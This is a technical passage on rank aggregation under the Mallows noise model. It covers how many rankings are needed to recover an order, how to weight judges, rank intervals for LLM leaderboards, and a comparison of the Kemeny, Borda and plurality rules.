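The logarithmic bounds hold for a fixed φ, and they can make recovery look easier than it is when judges are unreliable. After n rankings, the truly higher item in an adjacent pair leads by nδ votes on average, while random variation shifts that lead by roughly √n votes. For the lead to reliably exceed the variation, n has to be several times 1/δ². Since δ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ), the number of rankings needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − φ)² as φ approaches 1.

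The normal approximation gives a formula for one adjacent pair:

n ≈ z² × 4φ/(1 − φ)²

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the expected lead must exceed zero. For a 5 per cent chance of error, z is 1.645. At φ = 0.5, the factor 4φ/(1 − φ)² is 8, so about 22 rankings are enough. At φ = 0.9, the factor is 360, so the same accuracy takes about 975 rankings.

| φ | Margin of an adjacent pair | Rankings for 5% error on one pair | Rankings before the ceiling for 20 items reaches 95% |
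|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 22 | 53 |
| 0.7 | 0.176 | 84 | 205 |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 975 | 2,370 |
| 0.95 | 0.026 | 4,110 | 10,000 |

All the figures in the last two columns use the normal approximation. At φ = 0.9, adding up the errors for all pairs shows that about 2,800 rankings are enough for 20 items, so the true requirement again lies in a fairly narrow range. Raising φ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of rankings needed by more than 40, while going from 20 items to 200 at φ = 0.5 less than doubles it.

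Mao and Wu prove that this rate is correct. Their majority argument needs a constant times ln m/(1 − φ)² rankings, and they show that, for a list of fixed length, no method can improve on the order 1/(1 − φ)² as the noise increases. Busa-Fekete and colleagues state a requirement that grows only as 1/(1 − φ), but their proof relies on a bound with the square of the margin in the exponent, so it supports only growth as 1/(1 − φ)². The lower bound of Caragiannis and colleagues is valid at every noise level but too low when the noise is high, because it also grows only as 1/(1 − φ). For 20 items at φ = 0.9, it gives a minimum of just 56 rankings.

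High noise also increases the number of rankings needed much more when the population has several reference rankings. For a mixture of two equally large groups, each with its own reference, Mao and Wu show that the number needed by even the best method grows as 1/(1 − φ)⁴. Majorities on single pairs are no longer enough. If the two groups have exactly opposite reference orders, every pair splits evenly, and the groups can be detected only from correlations between answers to different pairs.

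### Judges with different noise levels

Chierichetti and colleagues allow each judge to have a separate dispersion φ. They describe each judge's noise with β = ln(1/φ), which is close to 1 − φ when the noise is high. They show that exact recovery is possible once the sum of β² over the judges, with each term capped at 1, reaches a constant times ln m. A judge with φ = 0.5 adds 0.48 to this sum and a judge with φ = 0.9 adds 0.011, so about 43 judges with φ = 0.9 contribute as much as one with φ = 0.5.

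They also prove a lower bound using only two items. If the sum of β² is below a small constant, every method fails with a probability that does not shrink. Their sufficient and necessary conditions therefore differ by a factor of ln m. When all judges have the same noise level, the argument from disjoint pairs closes this gap, because about m/2 independent majorities must all be right.

To get the most information from a mixed panel, the count must give more weight to the reliable judges. For an adjacent pair, a vote from a judge with dispersion φ changes the log-likelihood ratio by ln(1/φ), so the best weight for that vote is β = ln(1/φ). Chierichetti and colleagues use nearly this rule but cap the weight at 1.

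Suppose 20 careful judges have φ = 0.5 and 200 hurried ones have φ = 0.9. Under the normal approximation, a majority vote of the careful judges alone gets the order of an adjacent pair wrong about 6 per cent of the time. A simple majority of all 220 judges raises the error to about 12 per cent, because the hurried judges increase the random variation proportionally more than the signal. Weighting every vote by β lowers the error to about 4 per cent.

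At the other extreme, a single ranking can be enough. Chierichetti and colleagues note that one ranking matches the reference with probability at least 1 − ε if φ is no larger than ε/m, because the judge then misorders each of the m − 1 adjacent pairs with probability below ε/m. For 20 items and a 5 per cent failure chance, the limit is φ = 0.0025, which corresponds to a judge who misorders an adjacent pair about once in 400 times.

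### Estimating the noise is easier than finding the order

If the reference ranking is known, all the information a ranking contains about the dispersion φ lies in its number of reversals, which is a sum of independent counts, one per item. A ranking of m items therefore gives about m separate pieces of evidence about φ, but only one noisy vote on the order of any particular adjacent pair.

Longer lists make φ easier to estimate but the exact order harder to recover. For a long list of m items, the estimate of φ from one ranking has a standard error of roughly (1 − φ) × √(φ/m). With 1,000 items at φ = 0.5, the expected number of reversals is 997 with a standard deviation of about 45, so counting them estimates φ with a standard error of about 0.01. Yet about 333 of the 999 adjacent pairs in that ranking are in the wrong order.

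Mukherjee (2013), in *Estimation in exponential families on permutations*, showed that a single ranking can be enough to estimate the parameter of such models as the list grows. Busa-Fekete and colleagues then found the rate for the Kendall tau version. When the reference order is known, one ranking of m items gives an error in φ of order at most √(ln(1/ε)/m), with probability at least 1 − ε. With n rankings, the bound becomes √(ln(1/ε)/(mn)).

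In practice the reference is usually unknown as well. The order with the smallest total distance to the observed rankings does not depend on φ, so an analyst can estimate the reference first and φ afterwards. But this biases the estimate of φ downward, because the fitted reference is never further from the rankings than the true reference is, which makes the data look less noisy than they are. With only one ranking, the fitted reference is that ranking itself, so the distance and the estimate of φ are both zero.

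Tang (2018) proved in *Mallows Ranking Models* that the maximum-likelihood estimate of the concentration parameter, which is large when noise is low, is biased. According to the summary in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (2022), the estimate is too high on average for any finite number of judges, but the bias approaches zero as judges are added.

The number of rankings needed is so sensitive to φ that a small error in a pilot study's estimate can make the main study much too small. If the true value is 0.8 and the pilot estimate is 0.7, the factor 4φ/(1 − φ)² comes out as 31 instead of 80, and the main study would collect about 40 per cent of the rankings it needs.

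Chierichetti and colleagues estimate each judge's noise without fitting a reference ranking. They use the judge's smallest Kendall tau distance to any other judge, divided by the number of items. The expected distance between two judges' rankings is between half the sum and the full sum of their expected distances from the reference, so it roughly measures their noise. On long lists, the resulting estimate of β can still be off by a constant such as ln 2, or 0.69, which is as large as β itself at φ = 0.5. The estimate improves if at least one judge makes almost no errors, because that judge's ranking can stand in for the reference. A rough estimate can be good enough for setting weights, because the recovery rule still works when the weights are wrong by a constant factor, though it needs more rankings.

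Estimation is straightforward with few items and many rankings. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) fits a Mallows model to 15,000 judge rankings of five language models. It tries all 120 possible orders to find the reference order, then chooses φ by maximum likelihood. All 1,000 refits on resampled data gave the same order.

That stability is expected from the formulas in this section. If the 15,000 rankings were independent draws from a Mallows model, they would be enough to recover the exact order of five items with 95 per cent probability even at a φ of about 0.96. But resampling measures only the variation between draws, so it cannot reveal a bias that the judges share.

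## Where the remaining errors lie and how to report them

At φ = 0.5, the majorities from 25 rankings put all 20 items in the right order only about 43 per cent of the time. The estimate is still nearly always close to the reference, since more than three of the 190 majorities are wrong in only about 1 per cent of such sets of rankings. The table gives the expected number of wrong majorities by gap.

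| Rankings | Adjacent | Gap 2 | Gap 3 or more | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 9% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.4% |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.0007 | 0.4% |

Using 25 rankings instead of one cuts errors on adjacent pairs by a factor of eight and errors on pairs three or more places apart by a factor of nearly 10,000. A third of rankings reverse any given adjacent pair, so with moderately bad luck more than half of the 25 will reverse it. Only one ranking in 15 reverses a pair with gap 5, so 13 reversals among 25 rankings would be extremely unlikely.

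The share of correct pairs, a natural measure of approximate recovery, means little without the length of the list, because the share of reversed pairs falls as items are added. At φ = 0.5, a single ranking of 200 items has 99 per cent of its pairs right, even though about 197 are reversed. Reaching the same share with 20 items takes 17 rankings.

A simulation by Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) fits these calculations. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* studies how to rank AI agents across many tasks, treating each task's ranking as a noisy copy of one overall order. They generated 1,000 data sets from the Mallows model, each with 8 agents and 50 task rankings, and computed the Kemeny order for each. At φ = 0.3, the Kemeny order matched the true order every time. At φ = 0.6, the true order had the best possible Kemeny score in 822 data sets, close to the roughly 830 predicted from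 the binomial error rates for adjacent pairs.

Those 822 include data sets in which another order scored equally well, because 50 rankings can split 25 to 25 on a pair. Breaking such ties at random gives exact recovery in roughly three quarters of the data sets. The errors in the rest are small. Lanctot and colleagues put the average share of wrong pairs at about 0.5 per cent, but it must be above 0.6 per cent if each of the 178 failures has at least one wrong pair out of 28.

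### How far items end up from their true places

In *Sorting from Noisy Information*, Braverman and Mossel (2018) ask how far the Kemeny order can put an item from its true position when there are too few rankings to settle the whole order. For a fixed number of rankings n and a long list of m items, they prove that, with high probability, no item is further away than a constant times

ln m / (n × ln(1/φ))

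A longer list has more places where the votes can badly misplace an item, but the chance of a displacement falls exponentially with its size, so the largest displacement grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The total displacement, summed over all items, grows in proportion to the list's length because every stretch of the list adds a few errors. Braverman and Mossel prove this linear growth for independent noisy comparisons of all pairs, and state it for Mallows rankings too.

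With 1,000 items and 25 rankings at φ = 0.5, the chance of recovering the exact order is below one in a billion. But the majority is expected to be wrong on only about 44 of the 499,500 pairs, of which about 42 are adjacent and two have gap 2. The worst-placed item is probably only two places from its true position.

The proven constants are far too large for a calculation like this. With a failure probability of 2/m, the bound for the Kemeny order at φ = 0.5 never drops below about 1,200 places, regardless of the number of rankings, so it rules out no displacement in a list of 1,000 items. The theorem is useful for judging how fast displacement grows, but the binomial error rates are a better guide to its size.

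Braverman and Mossel also bound the probability that an item's average position across the rankings is far from its true position. With 25 rankings of 20 items at φ = 0.5, the chance that any item's average is off by seven or more places is at most about one in 44,000. For deviations of five places or fewer, the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. An item's average position can also be a biased estimate of its true position, even with unlimited data. The top item can only move down, so at φ = 0.5 its average settles near 2 instead of 1.

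### Finding the best item or the top few

Many users of a ranking need only its first entry. The best item has m − 1 rivals, so it might seem that a longer list would require more rankings. But distant rivals add almost nothing to the risk. If a single ranking reverses a pair with probability q, then a standard bound for the chance of a wrong majority is

P(majority wrong) ≤ (4q(1 − q))^(n/2)

For a rival k places below the best item, q is roughly proportional to kφ^k. The bounds for successive rivals therefore shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite even for an infinitely long list. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't give a finite sum in that case, because its bound for each rival, exp(−nδ²/2), never falls below exp(−n/2), however weak the rival.

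With 25 rankings at φ = 0.5, the best item has a 4.15 per cent chance of losing the majority vote to the second item, a 0.21 per cent chance of losing it to the third and a 0.004 per cent chance of losing it to the fourth. It has at least a 95.6 per cent chance of beating all its rivals, whether the list has 20 items or 20,000. No method can guarantee a 95 per cent chance of identifying the best item with fewer than 23 rankings, because telling the first item from the second takes that many. At φ = 0.9, the normal approximation gives a requirement of about 1,000 rankings, again for any length of list.

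Braverman and Mossel point out that the probability that a Mallows ranking puts the true best item first does not shrink to zero as the number of items, m, grows. This property is special to full rankings. If a judge makes one independent noisy comparison of every pair, the chance that the best item wins the most comparisons falls roughly as 1/√m.

Identifying the top five as a group, in any order, takes just as few rankings. Every member must rank above every non-member, but only one of these pairs is adjacent, while two have gap 2 and three have gap 3. With 25 rankings, the pairs' error probabilities add up to 4.6 per cent. Putting the top five in the right order as well takes more rankings, because five adjacent pairs must be correct.

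| Goal at φ = 0.5 | Rankings enough for 20 items | For 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Best item | 25 | 25 |
| Top five as a group | 25 | 25 |
| Top five in order | 47 | 47 |
| Complete order | 67 | 103 |

All the figures allow a 5 per cent chance of failure and use pairwise majorities. Each judge still ranks the whole list, so these savings reduce the number of judges but not the work each one does.

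Lanctot and colleagues define an error measure that can be set to any of these goals. It adds the share of the true top k missing from the estimated top k, weighted by (m − k)/(m − 1), to the share of wrongly ordered pairs among the true top k, which gets the remaining weight. For k = 1, only identifying the best agent counts, and for k = m, only the order counts. With eight agents and k = 3, a single adjacent swap gives an error of 0.24 if it exchanges the third and fourth agents, 0.10 if it exchanges the first and second, and zero if it exchanges the fifth and sixth. How much harm a swap does in practice also depends on how much the two items differ in quality, which the Mallows model leaves out.

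### Probabilities instead of a single order

A single estimated order doesn't show which pairs are uncertain. Bayesian inference shows this by giving each possible reference ranking a probability. It multiplies a prior distribution over rankings by the likelihood of the data. If the prior treats all orders as equally likely and φ is known, the posterior probability of an order is proportional to φ raised to its total distance from the observed rankings.

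Recall the five readers of three medical answers, two of whom wrote abc, while the others wrote acb, bac and bca. Their rankings give these posterior probabilities:

| Reference | Total distance | Probability, φ = 0.5 | Probability, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 4 | 58% | 31% |
| bac | 5 | 29% | 25% |
| acb | 7 | 7% | 16% |
| bca | 8 | 4% | 13% |
| cab | 10 | 1% | 8% |
| cba | 11 | 0.5% | 7% |

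Adding up rows gives the probabilities of more specific claims. At φ = 0.5, a is above b with probability 67 per cent, and both are above c with probability 88 per cent. A fair summary is that a and b probably both beat c, and that a is only slightly favoured over b. The value of φ affects the confidence in the best-supported order but not which order it is. The order abc comes first in both columns, but the probability that a and b both beat c is only 56 per cent at φ = 0.8.

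In *Probabilistic Preference Learning with the Mallows Rank Model*, Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2018) turn this into a practical method for longer lists and an unknown φ. They place a prior on the noise as well as on the reference. They write the exponent as α/n times the distance, where n is the number of items, so α/n corresponds to β = ln(1/φ). In their simulations, the conclusions about the reference hardly depended on the prior for α.

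Twenty items have too many possible orders to list, so the algorithm draws a sample from the posterior. It starts from some order, picks an item at random, moves it up or down by a limited number of places and shifts the items in between to make room. If the new order has a larger total distance from the data, the algorithm accepts it with probability φ raised to the power of the increase. Otherwise it always accepts the move. Both rules include a small correction because some moves are more likely to be proposed than their reverses. The algorithm alternates these moves with updates of the noise parameter, and after many rounds it visits each order about in proportion to its posterior probability.

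The summaries are easy to compute from the sample. The share of sampled orders with a above b estimates the probability that a is truly better than b, and the share with a in the top five estimates the probability that a belongs there. Vitelli and colleagues note that maximum likelihood does not readily provide such probabilities. Their method also works with other distances and incomplete rankings.

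Stating an order only when it is sufficiently probable, and otherwise declaring a tie, removes most of the errors. For an adjacent pair at φ = 0.5, when the rest of the order is known, a lead of five votes gives odds of 32 to 1 that the leading item truly ranks higher, a probability of 97 per cent. A lead of three gives 89 per cent. If an analyst with 25 rankings of 20 items requires a probability of at least 95 per cent, an average of 3.3 of the 19 adjacent pairs are declared tied, and the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 0.79 to 0.11.

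### Rank intervals, ties and partial orders

A reader who cares about one item may prefer a range of ranks, such as second to seventh. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends rank intervals over score intervals for comparing models.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) describe one way to build rank intervals in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, which is to test each model against every rival. The best rank a model could hold is one more than the number of rivals that are significantly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. Testing many rivals increases the risk of a false finding, so they apply Holm's correction. It compares the smallest p-value with the significance threshold divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with a slightly looser threshold, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

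The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws new data sets of the same size from the observed data, with replacement, and records how much the ranks vary. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, both methods covered the true ranks about 98 per cent of the time or more when no models tied. With tied models, the bootstrap's coverage fell to 66 per cent, while the tests' coverage stayed at 98 per cent. If two models are truly equal, a correct interval has to include both places. But whichever model happens to lead in the data will also lead in most of the resamples, so the bootstrap tends to rank one above the other.

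If each of 20 models has a 95 per cent interval for its rank, one interval on average can still miss the true rank. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore distinguishes marginal sets, which contain the true rank of one given model with the stated probability, from simultaneous sets, which contain the true ranks of all models at once with that probability. A marginal set is enough to decide whether one model belongs in the top five, but a decision that depends on the order of several models needs the wider simultaneous sets. The simultaneous sets give a partial order, which ranks the pairs that the data can separate and leaves the others unranked.

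Intervals can also describe where a model would rank on a new task. Neuhof and Benjamini build these prediction intervals from the rank intervals on the tasks already observed. More data on each task narrows a confidence interval, but it need not narrow a prediction interval much, because a model's true rank can vary from task to task. Similarly, under the Mallows model, enough rankings remove the uncertainty about the reference ranking, but at φ = 0.5 the next judge will still reverse a third of the adjacent pairs on average.

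### A Mallows consensus over five language models

The sortition study, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, shows how a stable consensus can coexist with a weakly separated pair. It compares five versions of a Llama language model: the base model and four that were trained on people's preferences between answers. The "full" version used all 1,394 raters, and the "weighted" version used the same raters but weighted them to correct for demographic imbalance. The "US" version used a representative subset of 230 raters, and the "panel" version used 145 raters chosen by lottery to match the US population. Another model, GPT-5.2, ranked the five versions' answers to 3,000 questions, five times each.

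The consensus order is panel, US, weighted, full, base. The 1,000 identical refits mentioned earlier were for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. All the refits for the 3-billion version also returned this order, as did 94 per cent of those for the 1-billion version.

The study reports φ = 0.219 for the largest model, but if φ means the dispersion, this value does not fit the study's own win rates. The judge would then rank the panel version above the full version, which is three places lower, about 98 per cent of the time, but the study found 62 per cent. If 0.219 is β instead, the dispersion is 0.80 and the predicted win rate is 63 per cent, so the judge's rankings are much noisier than a dispersion of 0.219 would imply.

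At that dispersion, the Mallows model predicts that the higher of two adjacent versions wins 55 per cent of the time. The panel version beat the US version 57.6 per cent of the time, but the weighted version beat the full version only 52.0 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 50.6 to 53.4). A single φ therefore makes the order of the weighted and full versions look more certain than it is.

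The 1-billion results support the same conclusion. Their fitted dispersion is about 0.87, and 15,000 independent draws from a Mallows model with that dispersion would almost never produce a different consensus, yet 6 per cent of the refits did. The most likely cause is again the weighted and full versions, which have the closest average scores. On average, the judge placed 1.88 versions below the weighted one and 1.84 below the full one.

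The bootstrap also treats the 15,000 rankings as independent, although they come in groups of five from the same judge on the same question. For the 8-billion model, resampling whole questions gives an interval for the weighted version's win rate that is about 1.7 times as wide as independent rankings would give. With that correction, the probability that the two versions are in the right order is still above 99 per cent. If a single close pair explains the 94 per cent for the 1-billion model, the same correction would lower that figure to roughly 80 per cent.

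Both calculations treat the five trained models as fixed. The panel version was trained on one panel drawn by lottery, and another draw would have produced a somewhat different model. The refits therefore measure how stable the judge's ranking of these five models is, but give little evidence about whether retraining with the same methods would produce the same order.

### Leaderboards built on human votes

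On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users choose between two models' answers to their own question. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the chance that one model beats the other. Unlike in the Mallows model, neighbours on this leaderboard can have scores that are far apart or almost equal.

Neuhof and Benjamini computed rank intervals for 45 models from a public set of about 140,000 of these votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first. The next seven models had intervals such as 2 to 7 and 2 to 8, so the data could not determine which of them was second. The tenth-place model had an interval of 9 to 18, and the twentieth-place model 11 to 24. Each model had taken part in more than 2,000 comparisons. The leaderboard's own published intervals matched Neuhof and Benjamini's for about half of the models and were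 narrower for others.

Machine-scored contests can show the same pattern. In *MathDuels* (2026), 19 language models set and solve mathematics problems for one another. The two best models and the four worst formed clear groups, but the rank ranges of the models in between overlapped, and the average range covered about five places.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the difference between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes and then recalculates all the scores exactly. Any change it reports is therefore real, but it can miss smaller sets that would also change the ranking. To test the top k, it only has to check pairs with one model on each side of the cut-off,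 starting with those that have the closest scores.

Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped first and second place, which two versions of GPT-4 held. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes swapped fifth and sixth place, which changed which models were in the top five.

These results show that the pairs were almost tied, but they don't measure how much the ranking would vary with a new sample of voters. When Huang and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards they tested, the leader stayed the same in every trial. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that let models share a place when their bootstrap intervals overlap. Changing the group in first place under that system took 29 votes instead of two, still only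 0.05 per cent of the total.

The most robust leaderboard in the study was MT-bench, where changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully designed questions may explain this. But MT-bench compares only six models, so adjacent models may be further apart in quality.

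## How different aggregation rules cope with the noise

The number of rankings needed to recover the true order exactly also depends on the rule that combines them. Suppose five readers rank four medical answers, a, b, c and d. Two write abcd, one writes abdc, one writes bcad and one writes bcda.

The Kemeny rule returns the order with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the rankings. Here that is abcd, with a total of 6. It agrees with the majority on all six pairs, so no other order can have a smaller total, and the runner-up, bacd, has 7. The Borda rule gives an answer three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, so it sorts the answers by average position. Plurality counts only first places.

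| Answer | First places | Borda points | Average position | Pairwise majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 10 | 2.0 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 12 | 1.6 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 2.8 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 2 | 3.6 | 0 |

Borda returns bacd. Plurality puts a first and b second but cannot separate c from d, although four of the five readers prefer c.

Borda ranks b first because the two readers who prefer b to a place a third or last, so a loses many points. Under the Mallows model, only a's three-to-two lead over b affects the choice between abcd and bacd, not how far below b those two readers place a. At φ = 0.5, that lead makes the observed rankings twice as probable if the true order is abcd as they would be if it were bacd.

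### Why no rule beats Kemeny

The Kemeny order is the maximum-likelihood estimate at every noise level, because each extra reversal in the total distance multiplies the probability of the data by φ, which is below 1. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that Kemeny also recovers the true order most often, which does not follow from maximum likelihood alone. They first sum a rule's chances of success over all m! possible true orders. Each possible set of rankings contributes its probability under the order that the rule returns. Kemeny returns an order that maximizes this probability, so no rule has a larger sum.

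The second step uses symmetry. If Kemeny breaks ties at random, it treats all items alike, so its chance of success is the same whichever order is true. Any other rule's chances of success, summed over all possible true orders, are no larger than Kemeny's, so it does no better than Kemeny for at least one true order. Therefore, for any number of items or rankings, no rule can guarantee a higher chance of exact recovery than Kemeny.

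Caragiannis and colleagues give a small example of why the symmetry is necessary. There are three possible truths and four possible outcomes, and the analyst sees one outcome. The outcomes have probabilities 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5 under the first truth, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 under the second, and 1/4 each under the third. Maximum likelihood picks the third truth after any of the first three outcomes and the second truth after the fourth. It never picks the first truth, so it is always wrong when that truth holds. Changing the rule to pick the first truth after the third outcome makes it right with probability at least 1/5, whichever truth holds.

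The proof counts any ranking other than the true order as a failure, so it leaves open whether some other rule gets fewer pairs wrong on average when there is too little data for exact recovery.

### The cost of finding the Kemeny order

Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so checking them all is impractical. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that the Kemeny problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of problems that have no known ones.

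The difficulty comes from cycles in the majority preferences. The rankings abc, bca and cab give two-to-one majorities for a over b, b over c and c over a, so any order must overrule at least one majority. With three items it is easy to see which majority to overrule, but in a long list thousands of cycles can overlap, and overruling a majority to break one cycle may leave others intact.

Madarasi (2026) proves in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that finding a Kemeny order is computationally hard even with just three rankings that split two to one on every pair. The proof takes a known hard problem, dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, and converts it into three rankings for which any Kemeny order gives a best division. Peters proved the same result independently, with a construction that the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found.

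Madarasi also shows that the difficulty ends when more than two thirds of the rankings support the majority on every pair. The majorities then form an order, which is the only Kemeny order. To see why, suppose that more than two thirds put a above b and more than two thirds put b above c. Then more than one third do both, and so put a above c. This rules out a majority of more than two thirds for c over a, so three items can't form a cycle. Longer cycles are also impossible, because any such cycle would include three items that form a cycle themselves. If the required support is two thirds or less, the problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of rankings from three upwards.

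Mallows rankings are very different from Madarasi's hard cases, in which three rankings split two to one on every pair. Any two of those three rankings disagree on about two thirds of all pairs on average, more than the half expected of completely random orders. Mallows rankings of a long list agree about nearly all distant pairs unless φ is close to 1. With enough rankings, the pairwise majorities usually form an order, which is then the Kemeny order, so finding it only requires counting votes. For 25 rankings of 20 items, that means counting 4,750 pairwise preferences.

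Braverman and Mossel address the harder case of too few rankings to rule out cycles. Their algorithm starts by sorting the items by average position. With high probability, both this order and the Kemeny order are close to the reference, and so to each other. If no item has to move more than k places, the algorithm can cut the list into halves, quarters and smaller blocks. Only items near the edges of a block could belong either inside or outside it, which leaves at most 2^(4k) possible sets of items for each block. The algorithm stores the best order for every such set and combines the blocks.

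The running time is at most proportional to m × k² × 2^(6k), where m is the number of items. For 20 items and k = 2, this is about 330,000. On Mallows data, k needs to grow only with the logarithm of m, and adding rankings reduces it. The running time is therefore polynomial in m and approaches linear growth as the number of rankings rises. The guarantee can fail, with a small probability that the user can set in advance.

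A simpler method, local Kemenization, starts from any order and swaps two neighbours whenever a majority prefers the lower one, until no such pair remains. If the majority preferences form a single order, the process always ends at that order, which is the Kemeny order, even when it starts from a Borda order. Otherwise, it can stop at an order that does not have the lowest total distance to the rankings. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* tested the method on 100 rankings of eight items, with 30 of the rankings corrupted, and it reached the lowest possible total distance in nearly every trial.

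### Rules that follow the pairwise majorities

Caragiannis and colleagues call a rule pairwise-majority consistent if it returns the majority order whenever the majorities form one. They prove that Kemeny and four other well-known rules have this property:

- Slater returns the order that overrules the fewest majorities, however large or small each majority is.
- Copeland sorts the items by the number of rivals that each one beats.
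- Ranked pairs accepts the majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
- Schulze compares chains of majorities. A chain from a to b is as strong as its weakest link, and a goes above b if the strongest chain from a to b is stronger than the strongest chain back.

When the pairwise majorities form an order, Slater, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze all return it. Slater returns it because it overrules no majority. Copeland does so because, with m items, the top item beats m − 1 others, the next beats m − 2, and so on. Ranked pairs never has to skip a majority. Under Schulze, no chain of majorities leads from a lower item to a higher one, because such a chain would complete a cycle.

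All five rules therefore return the reference ranking once the majority orders every pair of items correctly. The number of rankings this takes grows only logarithmically with the number of items. At φ = 0.5, 67 rankings of 20 items are enough to give each rule a 95 per cent chance of recovering the reference.

Aggregation rules can differ when the majorities form a cycle. In Condorcet's example of 60 voters, 42 prefer b to c, 35 prefer c to a, and 33 prefer a to b. Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze all return bca. Ranked pairs accepts b over c, then c over a, and skips a over b. Schulze ranks b above a because the chain from b to a through c has strength 35, against 33 for the direct link from a to b. Copeland gives each item one win, and Slater has three equally good orders because it ignores the sizes of the majorities.

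Cycles are uncommon in Mallows data with a moderate number of rankings. They require a wrong majority on a pair with gap 2 or more, or wrong majorities on two adjacent pairs that share an item. For 25 rankings of 20 items at φ = 0.5, the probability of either error is below 8 per cent. All the majorities are correct in only about 43 per cent of such data sets, so in roughly half of them all five rules return the same wrong order, usually with one or two adjacent pairs reversed. A more elaborate way of resolving cycles does not correct these reversals.

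### Plurality

Plurality fails at exact recovery because low-ranked items almost never come first. Take any ranking with item i of the reference in first place, and exchange it with item i + 1. This adds exactly one reversal, as any exchange of correctly ordered adjacent items does. Item i + 1 is therefore φ times as likely to come first as item i, and

P(item i comes first) = φ^(i−1) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1))

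For 20 items at φ = 0.5, the top item comes first in half of the rankings, the second in a quarter and the third in an eighth. The 19th item comes first in about two rankings in a million and the 20th in about one in a million. With 100 rankings, the chance that either of them comes first in any ranking is about 0.03 per cent, so plurality almost always has no first-place votes with which to order them.

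Caragiannis and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the number of rankings needed, by comparing two true orders that differ only in the last two items. If neither item ever comes first, the first-place votes are equally probable under both orders, and no tie-breaking rule can be right for both. For 20 items and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the bound is 157,000 rankings. The number actually needed is higher, because one first-place vote for either item does not establish which is better. Ordering the last two items correctly 95 per cent of the time takes about 8.5 million rankings, by the normal approximation. At φ = 0.5, each additional item doubles that number.

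The veto rule, which counts only last places, has the mirror-image problem at the top of the list.

Plurality does much better if the goal is just to find the best item. At φ = 0.5, it needs about 30 rankings to put the first item ahead of the second 95 per cent of the time, compared with 22 for a majority vote between the two. The length of the list hardly matters, because first-place votes go mostly to the top few items.

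In *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020), Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang report simulation results that fit this pattern. For each setting, they drew 1,000 sets of Mallows rankings of seven items and checked how often plurality chose the same winner as rules that use the complete rankings.

| φ | Rankings | Same winner as Borda | Same winner as Copeland | Same winner as ranked pairs |
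|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 59% | 50% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 77% | 73% | 75% |

With 1,000 or more rankings at φ = 0.7, the plurality winner matched the Borda winner in every data set, for lists of 7 to 20 items. This measures only agreement between the rules, so a data set counts as a success even if both rules pick the same wrong item. At φ = 0.9, rules that use complete rankings also make many mistakes. With 500 rankings, a majority vote puts the true second item above the true first about 12 per cent of the time.

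### Borda

Borda uses every position, so it avoids plurality's problem. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that on the order of m² × ln(m/ε) rankings are enough for Borda to recover the exact order of m items with probability at least 1 − ε. This is an upper bound, so Borda may need fewer. With the constants from their proof, the bound for 20 items at φ = 0.5 and a 5 per cent failure chance is about 77,000 rankings.

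The factor m² comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference between two items' positions. The inequality allows for differences as large as the length of the list, but under the Mallows model an adjacent pair is extremely unlikely to end up that far apart.

Sima, Rana and Milenkovic (2024) use this fact in *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings* to remove the m². They prove that the items' expected positions follow the reference order, and combine this with a bound much like Bhatnagar and Peled's on how far an item strays. For any fixed φ below 1, a number of rankings proportional to ln(m/ε) is therefore enough for Borda, the same logarithmic rate as for Kemeny.

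The constant in their theorem is so large that, for the same 20 items, the bound is about 8.8 million rankings, more than a hundred times the older bound. The newer bound is smaller only for lists of more than about 210 items. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings*, a 2020 paper on lists that contain only each judge's favourites, gives another upper bound for Borda, which grows polynomially with the position of the pair.

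A direct calculation gives a far lower requirement for Borda. At φ = 0.5, the expected positions of two adjacent items in the middle of a long list are one place apart, and the difference between their positions in a single ranking has a standard deviation of about 3.5 places. At the top of the list, the expected difference is 0.67 places and the standard deviation is 2.4. In both cases, Borda needs about 1.6 times as many rankings as a majority vote to order the pair with the same reliability. Recovering the complete order of 20 items therefore takes Borda about 100 rankings.

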